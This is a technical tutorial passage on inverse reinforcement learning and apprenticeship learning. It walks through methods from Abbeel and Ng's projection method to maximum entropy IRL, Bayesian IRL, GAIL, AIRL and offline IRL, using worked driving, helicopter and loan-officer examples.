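Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version of the algorithm, the projection method, which can be done by hand. As an example, suppose a car is on a road with a right lane, a middle lane and a verge. One feature is 1 when the car is in the right lane, and the other is 1 when it is in the middle lane. Multiplying the feature expectations by 1 − γ turns them into discounted shares of the time. Always driving on the verge gives (0, 0), always driving in the right lane gives (1, 0), and always driving in the middle lane gives (0, 1). The expert spends 60% of the time in the right lane and 40% in the middle, so μ<sub>*E*</sub> = (0.6, 0.4).

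The projection method tracks a single point, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. The weights are the expert's feature expectations minus this point. After finding the best policy for those weights, the method draws a line from the point to the new policy's feature expectations and moves the point to the place on that line nearest the expert's.

| Round | Current point | Weights | Distance to expert | Best policy for these weights |
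|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.72 | Right lane, (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 | Middle lane, (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.42, 0.29) | (0.18, 0.11) | 0.21 | Right lane, (1, 0) |

Between rounds 2 and 3, the algorithm moves the current point along the line from (0.6, 0) to (0, 1). This line has direction (−0.6, 1) and squared length 1.36. The expert lies at (0, 0.4) relative to the current point, and the dot product of this vector with the direction is 0.4. The point therefore moves 0.4/1.36, or 29%, of the way along the line.

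Further iterations would move the point towards the expert in a zigzag of smaller and smaller steps, but they are unnecessary because a mixture of the policies already found matches the expert. Keeping to the right lane on 60% of journeys and to the middle lane on the other 40% gives feature expectations of 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4), exactly the expert's. The original version of the algorithm would stop here because its margin *t* is the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture of all the policies found, which is now zero.

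If the expert drives optimally and divides the time between two lanes, the lanes must be worth the same to that expert, as with weights of (0.5, 0.5), because otherwise it would be better to stay in one of them. None of the three rounds produced equal weights, and round 2 gave no value to the lane where the expert spends most of the time. The mixture is still worth 0.5 under the expert's weights, the same as the expert's own driving.

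Suppose instead that the expert is not optimal and that the expert's true weights are (0.9, 0.1). The expert's driving and the mixture are then each worth 0.58, while keeping to the right lane would be worth 0.9. That policy is on the learner's list, but the learner cannot identify it as better, though a person who tried out the policies might.

The mixture also does not drive like the expert, who may well change lanes on every journey. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) showed how to turn any mixture into a single policy of the same value. The method adds up how often the mixture takes each action in each state, discounting later steps, and chooses actions in those proportions. But many different policies can share the expert's feature expectations, and the original algorithm provides no basis for preferring one of them. Maximum entropy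 IRL later provided a way to choose.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Two theorems say how much work the method takes. The first says that, in both versions, the loop stops after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

The second says how many demonstrations, *m*, are enough for the learned policy to come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ:

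$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the error as a fraction of that maximum. With 10 features, an error of a tenth of the maximum and 95% confidence, (20/0.01) × log 400, or about 12,000, demonstrations are enough. The proof of the first theorem gives an upper limit of about 6,900 rounds for the same features and error. These are worst-case figures, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer demonstrations and rounds in practice.

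The second theorem follows from applying a standard bound on how far a sample average can differ from the true value to every feature at once. The proof allows half of the permitted error for estimating the expert's feature expectations and half for matching them. The formula's main advantage is that it does not depend on the number of states, because the learner has to estimate only *k* averages.

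Both theorems assume that the features cover everything the expert cares about. If they don't, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest amount by which the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features. For example, a loan officer may judge applicants partly by how they come across in an interview, which features drawn from a written file would miss. If the interview matters little to the officer, the apprentice does only slightly worse without it.

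### Two experiments

The first test was a gridworld of 128 by 128 squares. Abbeel and Ng divided it into 64 blocks and gave the learner one feature for each block. Each block had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a positive reward, and 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. By the theorem, about 100,000 demonstrations are enough for 64 features at the accuracy used above, but in the experiment the learner came close to the expert's performance with a handful.

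Copying was slower because the learner had to see the expert in many of the 16,384 squares and guessed in the others. Two other methods learned one rule of movement for each block. They did better than copying at first but never matched the expert, because these rules were too crude. The test favored the apprenticeship-learning algorithm, though, because the expert was optimal, the reward was a weighted sum of the learner's features, and the learner could solve exactly for the best policy.

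The second test used a simulated highway and a human driver. The car travelled at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic, so the driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One researcher drove for two minutes in each of five styles. For each style, the researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked a policy by looking at the results.

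| Style | Share of time in collision, demonstrator | Share of time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty: drive on the verge, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
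| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The learner picked up all five driving styles. In the nasty case, it inferred a positive reward weight of +0.234 for collisions and then hit other cars slightly more of the time than the demonstrator had. No step of the algorithm separates harmful aims from decent ones, so it imitated this driver as faithfully as one who wanted to avoid accidents. It would do the same with a loan officer who wanted to keep immigrants out.

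The large positive weight on "collision" did at least make the aim visible. The weights also hinted at a difference in motive that the behaviour alone does not show. The middle-lane driver spent as much time in collision as the right-lane nasty driver, 6.0%, but had a weight close to zero on collisions and a very large one, +0.813, on the middle lane. That fits a driver who hits cars out of indifference and not on purpose. It is encouraging that the weights made sense in five simulated drives, but Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and the lane example shows how far off they can be. We therefore can't rely on them to draw the same distinction between an officer who turns immigrants away deliberately and one whose other criteria happen to exclude them.

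### Imitation by another route

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that the algorithm is a way of imitating the expert. He describes each round's weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the reinforcement learning step as a search for behaviour that the classifier will label as the expert's. He concludes that the learner will never outperform the expert and will reproduce every quirk that a linear measurement can detect.

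The mixture of policies matches the expert's feature expectations by design, so it reproduces quirks such as the approval rate for immigrants in the lending example. If a person instead picks one policy from the list, they may recognize one that is better than the expert's. The improvement then comes from that person's judgement.

Christiano also describes what can go wrong when the learner can't match the expert. Suppose that a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. Only the human collects stars, so the algorithm assigns a reward to collecting them. The learner then tries to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by ignoring them. Abbeel and Ng exclude this case by assuming that the learner can always find the best policy. The reward learned in Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment captured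 the size of human edits but not their correctness, which looks like a milder form of the same problem.

Christiano's remedy is to let the expert see what the classifier has learned. A player who finds that the classifier recognizes expert play by the stars collected can stop collecting them, play well in some other way, and let the learner train again. If the classifier is a weighted sum of features, the expert may only need to read the coefficients. A loan officer who found a negative weight on "immigrant" could in principle do the same, but that would help only if the officer were willing to decide differently.

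Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, took imitation as their stated goal. They wanted an outdoor robot to plan routes the way a person would, including on terrain where nobody had shown it a route. Their method learns weights on the features of a map, such as colour or elevation, from example routes drawn on several maps. Write *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*) for the feature totals along route *y* on map *i*, and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> for the teacher's route. The weights should satisfy

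$$w \cdot f_i(y_i) \;\ge\; w \cdot f_i(y) + L_i(y) \qquad \text{for every route } y$$

where *L*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*) measures how far *y* departs from the teacher's route, for instance by counting the places it visits that the teacher's does not. Bad routes have to lose by a lot, and nearly correct ones only by a little. The method tolerates violations at a price, since no set of weights may satisfy every condition. Weights of zero no longer pass, because the left side would be 0 and the right side positive for any route that strays. This disposes of the useless reward that troubled Ng and Russell.

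To train the weights, the method repeatedly plans the best route with *L*<sub>*i*</sub> added as a bonus for straying from the teacher's route. After each plan, it compares the two routes' feature totals and adjusts the weights to favour the teacher's route. It needs only a fast route planner, which robots usually have already.

The method learned to follow roads in one part of a satellite image from one example route in a different part. With another example, it learned to stay hidden among the trees. Ratliff and colleagues also tried cloning on a second map, made with a laser scanner. The clone predicted the next step correctly 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly, as one would expect if its errors compounded.

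"Maximum Margin Planning" makes the more general objection that matching feature expectations assumes the expert acts nearly optimally in a known decision process and the learner can nearly match the expert's feature totals. Maximum margin planning does not assume that the expert has a reward at all, so it is safer for reproducing routes but a worse basis for claims about what the expert wanted.

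### Doing better than the expert

Matching a poor expert produces a poor apprentice. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee limits the learner's performance from above as well as from below. They removed the upper limit by adding one piece of knowledge, the sign of every weight. The designer defines each feature so that more of it is never worse, and the weights are then non-negative and add up to 1. The learner looks for the policy ψ that achieves

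$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big]$$

This is a game between the learner, who picks a policy, and an opponent, who picks the weights that make the policy do worst relative to the expert. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest. So *v*\* is the largest lead a policy can have on all the features at once. It is never negative, because the learner can always match the expert. The learned policy is worth at least the expert's value plus *v*\*, less a small error.

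On the road with two lanes and a verge, an expert at (0.6, 0.4) leaves no room for improvement, because more time in one lane means less in the other, so *v*\* is 0. Suppose the expert spends a fifth of the time on the verge and divides the rest equally between the lanes, which gives (0.4, 0.4). Abbeel and Ng's mixture would reproduce the time on the verge. If the designer has said that both lanes are good, a policy at (0.5, 0.5) exceeds the expert by 0.1 on each feature, and is therefore better by 0.1 whatever the exact weights are.

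The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares badly with the expert, and repeats. At the end it returns an equal mixture of all the policies found. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows slightly faster than the number of features. Syed and colleagues later wrote the problem as a single linear program, which ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments.

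Syed and Schapire compared their method with the projection method in a driving simulator. They defined the features so that speed counted as good, while collisions and leaving the road counted as bad.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Method with known signs | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
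| Bad expert, trying to crash | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Method with known signs | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Method with known signs, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert's apprentice drove safely, as one would have wanted the nasty driver's apprentice to do. But its results were the same as those of the system that had no expert. The bad driver taught it nothing useful, and its good behaviour came from the researchers' statement that collisions are bad. When a designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, the recommended practice is to include both the feature and its negative. If every feature is paired with its negative, *v*\* is zero and the method goes back to mimicking the expert.

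A bank could do the same by specifying that repaid loans are good, defaults are bad, and approving an immigrant is never bad in itself, which would exclude any reward for turning immigrants away. The method would guarantee an improvement only if some policy beat the officer on all these counts at once. The bank would also have to decide beforehand that the officer's treatment of immigrants was a fault, because the method can't infer that from the officer's files.

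### Helicopters

The well-known helicopter flights used the algorithm less directly than people often assume. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a reward with 24 features, mostly squared errors in position, speed and orientation, and penalties for large or abrupt control movements. They recorded a pilot and ran the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, but its intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly.

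The lane example suggests why. The algorithm chooses weights in each round to separate the expert from the policies found so far, and in round 2 it gave the right lane no weight. This is harmless in a simulation, but a real helicopter may crash if its controller puts no weight on altitude, even for one round.

So the researchers chose the weights by hand, using a procedure similar to the algorithm's. After each attempt, they found the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot and adjusted those weights. For example, the helicopter oscillated during flips under their first controller but not under the pilot, so they raised the penalty for abrupt control changes. The helicopter became the first to complete a forward flip and a sideways roll at low speed autonomously. It also flew "funnels", which are steeply pitched sideways circles. It held its position to within about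 1.5 metres on average over twelve circuits, while expert pilots can keep that up for only one or two.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, got much further by inferring the pilot's intended flight path instead of a reward. No pilot flies a manoeuvre perfectly, but the flaws tend to differ from one attempt to the next. The team collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre, kept the best five or so, and treated each as a noisy copy of a single intended path, sped up in some places and slowed down in others. An algorithm estimated the path and the timing together, subject to the physics of the helicopter. A simple average would not have worked, because the demonstrations were out of step with one another and the average of several possible flights may itself be impossible to fly. The reward then only had to penalize departures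 from the inferred path, and a wide range of hand-picked weights worked.

With this method, the helicopter flew whole airshows of aerobatic manoeuvres in quick succession. On its first attempt at one of them, its average position error was 3.29 metres, which fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers used the flight data to improve their model of the helicopter. They had repeatedly failed to write a workable path by hand for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, but the inferred path worked the first time. In separate tests, they switched off the engine in mid-air, and the helicopter landed safely all 25 times. The pilot agreed that the system flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

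The apprentice surpassed its expert here without anyone labelling features as good or bad, because combining several of the pilot's attempts cancels errors that vary between them. Combining them would not cancel an error the pilot made every time, such as drifting forwards during the flip. The researchers guarded against this by adding the kind of advice an instructor gives a beginner, for example that a good flip stays in one place.

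## Inferring a reward when experts are inconsistent

The helicopter pilot flew each manoeuvre a little differently every time, and loan officers are inconsistent too. Suppose an officer approves 90% of applicants with a clean record and 40% of otherwise identical applicants who missed one payment. If the officer always maximized a reward, they would approve some applicants of the same kind and refuse others only if both decisions scored the same. Since a refusal scores zero, approving either kind of applicant would also have to score zero. The missed payment would then have no effect on the reward, although it clearly matters to the officer. The only reward that makes all the officer's choices optimal is therefore useless, because it scores every choice equally.

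Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) found in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inconsistent experts cause problems for both earlier approaches. Maximum margin planning needs a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives, but there may be no such reward if the expert is imperfect or the features omit something the expert considers. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can still match an inconsistent expert, but many mixtures of policies do so, and the algorithm doesn't specify which to use.

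The usual remedy is to assume noisy rationality, meaning that the expert chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. For the loan officer, the odds of approval are then *e* raised to the application's score. Odds of 9 to 1 for a clean record give a score of ln 9, or 2.2. Odds of 2 to 3 for one missed payment give −0.4, so the missed payment lowers the score by 2.6. The officer's inconsistency is useful because its frequency indicates how strongly the officer prefers one decision to the other.

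### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential from a principle for choosing among probability distributions. Let ζ be a path, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, and let *f*<sub>ζ</sub> be its feature totals. The expert's average totals over the demonstrations are *f̃*. Many distributions over paths have this average, and most of them favour some paths for reasons that the features don't support. The principle of maximum entropy picks the least committed distribution, the one closest to treating all paths alike:

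$$\max_P \; -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$$

To solve this, attach a multiplier to each constraint, θ for the features and *c* for the total, and set the derivative with respect to each *P*(ζ) to zero:

$$-\ln P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta\cdot f_\zeta + c = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

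where *Z*(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all paths. The multipliers θ play the part of reward weights, and θ · *f*<sub>ζ</sub> is the reward of the path. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. This formula assumes that each action has a certain outcome.

For example, if a driver takes the fast one of two routes 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the rewards differ by ln 3, about 1.1. If the routes differ only in that the fast one saves ten minutes, each minute saved is worth 0.11 to this driver. On another trip, where the fast route saves twenty minutes, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1. Comparing that prediction with the driver's actual choices would test the exponential assumption.

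With more routes and features, one finds the weights by maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood and its gradient are

$$L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \ln Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the expert's observed features minus the features expected under the model. In the two-route example, a model with weights of zero predicts the fast route half the time, but the driver takes it 75% of the time. The difference is 0.25, so the algorithm raises the weight on the fast route until the difference reaches zero, at a weight of about 1.1. The likelihood has no false peaks where the algorithm could get stuck, and at its maximum the expected features match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too. If the driver never takes the slow route, however, the likelihood keeps rising as the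 weight grows, so the designer has to penalize large weights.

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm avoids listing them:

1. Work backwards from the end of the task, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that continue from each state.
2. Make the probability of each action its share of the sum at that state.
3. Work forwards from the starting state to find how often the model expects to visit each state, and add up the features.

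### Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The model used the same weights for every trip, whatever the destination. They discarded about 30% of the 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. They gave each method the start and destination and compared its predicted route with the driver's.

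| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Noisy choice at each junction, likeliest route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Noisy choice at each junction, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

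Maximum entropy did best on every measure, though it matched only 6.4 percentage points more of the distance than predicting the fastest route. The gap in log probability is more impressive, because the maximum entropy model gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability, on a geometric average, that the junction-by-junction model did. But the paper's text and table caption are inconsistent about whether these probabilities are for training trips or withheld ones, so they are weaker evidence than the route matches.

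The junction-by-junction model also assumes noisy rationality, but applies it separately to each turn, using the value of the best route after that turn. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The junction model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, and it gives different figures for the return trip. Maximum entropy gives each route a third in both directions. However, if a trivial detour turns the separate route into two nearly identical ones, maximum entropy raises the predicted share of drivers going that way from a third to a half. To limit such effects, and to save time, Ziebart and colleagues considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

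### When outcomes are random

Drivers mostly end up on the road they turn into, but many decisions have uncertain results. The 2008 method approximates these cases by multiplying each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its random outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this approximation can fail badly.

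Suppose a main road always gives a reward of 1, while a mountain shortcut gives 2 half the time and −100 the other half, when the car gets stuck in snow. The shortcut is worth −49 on average. The approximation gives the main road a score of *e*<sup>1</sup> = 2.7, a lucky trip over the mountain ½*e*<sup>2</sup> = 3.7, and an unlucky trip almost nothing. It therefore predicts that the driver will take the shortcut 58% of the time and nearly always be lucky, because it treats the weather as part of the driver's choice. If the approximation is instead used to infer the reward of a sensible driver who always avoids the mountain, it can fit that behavior only with a reward that puts little value on arriving early. Similarly, if a lender's reward depends on repayment, the approximation would treat repayment as something the lender could choose.

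The causal version counts only the uncertainty in the expert's choices, given what the expert knows when making them. It maximizes the expected discounted total of −ln π(*a* | *s*), again subject to matching the expert's features. The resulting policy satisfies

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &= \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \\
V(s) &= \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \\
\pi(a \mid s) &= e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}
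\end{aligned}
$$

*Q* is the value of taking an action and then continuing, averaged over the possible next states *s*′. *V* is a softened maximum, slightly larger than the best *Q*, because this expert gains something from keeping options open. In the mountain example, *Q* is −49 for the shortcut and 1 for the main road, so the model predicts that the driver will almost never take the shortcut. When every outcome is certain, the causal and original versions give the same predictions.

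The gradient is still observed minus expected features, but the likelihood view also allows a neural network to replace the weighted sum. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching justification no longer applies with a network, although the method seems to work well in practice. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that existing implementations only approximated the expected visits, and that an exact algorithm learned better rewards.

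### A distribution over rewards

Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of weights, with no indication of how many others fit nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate a probability for every candidate reward. They start with a prior, *P*(*R*), which describes how plausible each reward is before anyone sees the expert act. The likelihood of each recorded action is

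$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}}$$

where *Q*\* is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. The parameter α expresses confidence in the expert. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as α grows the expert approaches perfection. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihoods of all the recorded actions:

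$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

An invented lending example shows what the spread adds. An officer approves 75% of non-immigrants who submit a certain kind of application, which gives such applications a score of 1.1 if α is 1. The bank starts with three possible weights on "immigrant" that it thinks are equally plausible. It then finds that the officer approved 12 of 20 immigrants who submitted the same kind of application.

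| Weight on "immigrant" | Implied approval rate | Posterior after 12 of 20 | Posterior after 120 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 17% | under 0.01% |
| −0.55 | 63% | 49% | 97% |
| −1.10 | 50% | 34% | 3% |

A method that returned only the best-fitting weight would give −0.55 in both cases. Someone deciding whether to discipline the officer needs to know that there is a 17% chance the weight is zero given 20 applications, and almost no chance given 200.

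A learner that has to act must choose a policy even if it is unsure of the reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss, but this loss is measured by the expert's goals. After 20 applications, the average weight on "immigrant" is −0.64, so the system would refuse an immigrant whose application otherwise scored 0.5 and approve a non-immigrant with the same application.

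More data does not always narrow the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which an expert's policy keeps returning to one state, where chance determines whether the expert stays there or moves to one of two others. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain the policy, and watching the expert for longer would not show which is right, so the prior determines the answer. A prior might favour rewards that are zero almost everywhere or, for an adventure game, rewards that are similar in neighbouring states. Ng and Russell's linear program is a special case of this Bayesian approach. If the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, the program returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours mostly zero rewards, and its penalty on large rewards is in effect that prior.

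The posterior is too complicated to calculate directly, so the algorithm takes a random walk through possible rewards and spends more time at probable ones. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method did from two kinds of imperfect expert, one that had stopped learning too early and one that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The second expert's error is systematic, and random noise describes it poorly, so the more accurate results don't mean that the method had allowed for that error. Bayesian IRL is also hard to scale, and as of 2022 Gleave and Toyer knew of demonstrations only in relatively simple environments.

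### Training a classifier to recognize the expert

Features chosen by hand and repeated planning both become impractical for something like a walking robot. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, known as GAIL, dispense with both. Their starting point is a theorem about causal maximum entropy IRL. If the reward can be any function of states and actions, and nothing penalizes complicated ones, then inferring a reward and optimizing it yields a policy that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. With limited data this is a bad idea, because the learner would have to avoid everything that happens not to appear in the demonstrations. GAIL therefore aims for similar frequencies, which it compares with a classifier:

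1. Let the current policy act, and record its states and actions.
2. Train the classifier, or discriminator, to tell these records from the expert's.
3. Adjust the policy so that the classifier more often takes its actions for the expert's, and go back to step 1.

In symbols, with *D*(*s*, *a*) for the classifier's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, GAIL solves

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\ln D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

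where *H* is the causal entropy and λ sets how much it counts. Christiano's reading of Abbeel and Ng's weights as a classifier is literally true of GAIL. Because the classifier can examine any combination of features, a GAIL system trained on loan files would tend to reproduce the officer's treatment of immigrants even if the designer had defined no feature for it, provided the files contained enough information to detect it.

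Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid robot, it equalled the expert with every amount of data, while cloning never exceeded 60%. Matching hand-chosen features did worse than random actions on a task with a four-legged "ant". Cloning did better than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target. GAIL also needed about as many trials in the environment as were used to train the expert from the true reward.

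GAIL doesn't produce a reward that anyone can reuse. When it succeeds completely, the classifier can't tell learner from expert and outputs 0.5 everywhere, which says nothing about what either is aiming at. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, or AIRL, build the reward into the classifier:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

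If *f* could be any function of the state and action, it would end up equal to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. It would then reward doing what the expert did, so it would fail when the streets changed, as the navigation clone would.

The terms in *h* are meant to absorb this. Adding γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*) to a reward never changes which policy is best, because the additions cancel over a whole run, leaving an amount that depends only on the starting state. An unrestricted learner can therefore pick them up along with the true reward. If it stores them as rewards for particular actions, those rewards contain the old street map. AIRL puts the additions in *h* and keeps *g*, which depends only on the state, as the reward to reuse.

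Fu and colleagues tested this by training a simulated ant to run and then disabling two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the policy GAIL had learned before the change and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, so AIRL's reward had captured the aim, but it worked much less well than the true reward. Restricting the reward to states also lowered performance when nothing about the task changed. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 when the reward could also depend on actions.

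The proof that *g* equals the true reward, up to a constant, requires that the true reward depend only on states, that an action taken in a given state always lead to the same next state, and that training reach the best possible solution. The states must also be linked so that the learner can compare them. On a chessboard where every move goes to an adjacent square of the other colour, the learner can't compare black squares with white ones unless staying put is also allowed. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard test environments meet this last condition.

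AIRL guarantees a reusable reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, which in lending is the applicant. The reward for a loan decision also has to depend on the decision itself, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Learning from records alone

The older approach is still in use. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies maximum entropy IRL to payment fraud, where the "experts" are the fraudsters. It estimates feature expectations from samples and alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists the main developments since AIRL. They include work from 2025 on experts of differing skill and IQ-Learn (2021), which avoids training a classifier against the policy by learning a single value function that yields both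 a policy and a reward.

Much recent work concerns offline IRL, which Sun and van der Schaar define as the case where the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and can't interact further with the environment. A hospital can't try out treatments to test a candidate reward, so offline methods have to estimate from existing records what that reward would lead to. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) fits the reward by maximum likelihood without explicitly optimizing a policy. It relies on conservative value estimates, which are deliberately low for actions that the records don't cover. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also avoids repeatedly updating the reward and policy in turn, and uses a dataset collected from a reference policy instead of new trials. Its tests of the recovered reward included training a new policy and running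 it in the original simulated maze and kitchen, the kind of check that a hospital can't make.

Two other methods deal with records of mixed quality. In *TROFI* (2025), people rank some of the recorded runs, and the method learns a reward from the rankings. It then scores the whole dataset with that reward and trains a policy on it. The policy could improve on the recorded behaviour, but the people ranking the runs may have biases too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses several imperfect experts and keeps only the rewards consistent with all of them, so the set of possible rewards shrinks as more experts are added. It has an offline version for large problems.

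Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that offline IRL with an entropy term is the same probabilistic model as dynamic discrete choice, which econometricians have estimated since the 1980s. The older estimators struggle with many variables or need a separate estimate of the transition probabilities, and Kang presents a gradient-based one from 2025 as an alternative. Economists also tend to interpret the noise differently, as considerations that the decision-maker knows about and the researcher doesn't. For a loan officer, this could be how the applicant came across in the interview. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, but if the economists' interpretation is right, a bank that tried to remove the noise might remove some of the loan officer's judgement.

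For single loan decisions, these methods are unnecessary because the causal maximum entropy model reduces to logistic regression, which can be fitted from records alone.

### What to check

**Held-out likelihood.** The reward should predict decisions the learner hasn't seen. Suppose the officer who approves 90% of clean records and 40% of those with one missed payment sees equal numbers of each. Predicting a 50% chance of approval for everyone gives an average log probability of −0.69 per decision, and predicting the overall approval rate of 65% gives −0.65. Using the officer's true probabilities gives −0.50, and no model can do better on average because the officer is inconsistent. In practice this limit is unknown, but a flexible clone gives a rough idea of it. If the clone predicts much better than the reward does, the officer is probably using something the reward's features leave out.

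A learned reward that produces good performance still needs this test. Gleave and Toyer describe a simulated hopping robot that seems competent when it gets only a constant positive reward until it falls over. A learned reward could pass a performance test on this robot without containing any information about the expert.

Without a penalty on large weights, maximum entropy IRL matches the training averages of its own features, so that match shows only that the optimization worked. A more informative test compares the model's predictions with the expert's decisions on new records, using features that the model doesn't have. If a reward with no feature for immigrants predicts that the officer will approve 72% of a new batch of immigrant applicants, and the officer approves 60%, then the reward is missing something associated with being an immigrant. Identifying what is missing requires other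 methods, such as minimum-perturbation IRL.

**The assumed noise level.** Doubling α and halving every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the two can't be estimated separately from the record. This is harmless if the system just takes the best action, but it matters if the bank adds its own term to the reward, such as a bonus for lending to first-time borrowers, because the size of the bonus means nothing until the scale is fixed. In Bayesian IRL the prior can fix the scale, and the posterior may then change with α. Anyone who reports a posterior should recalculate it for several values of α.

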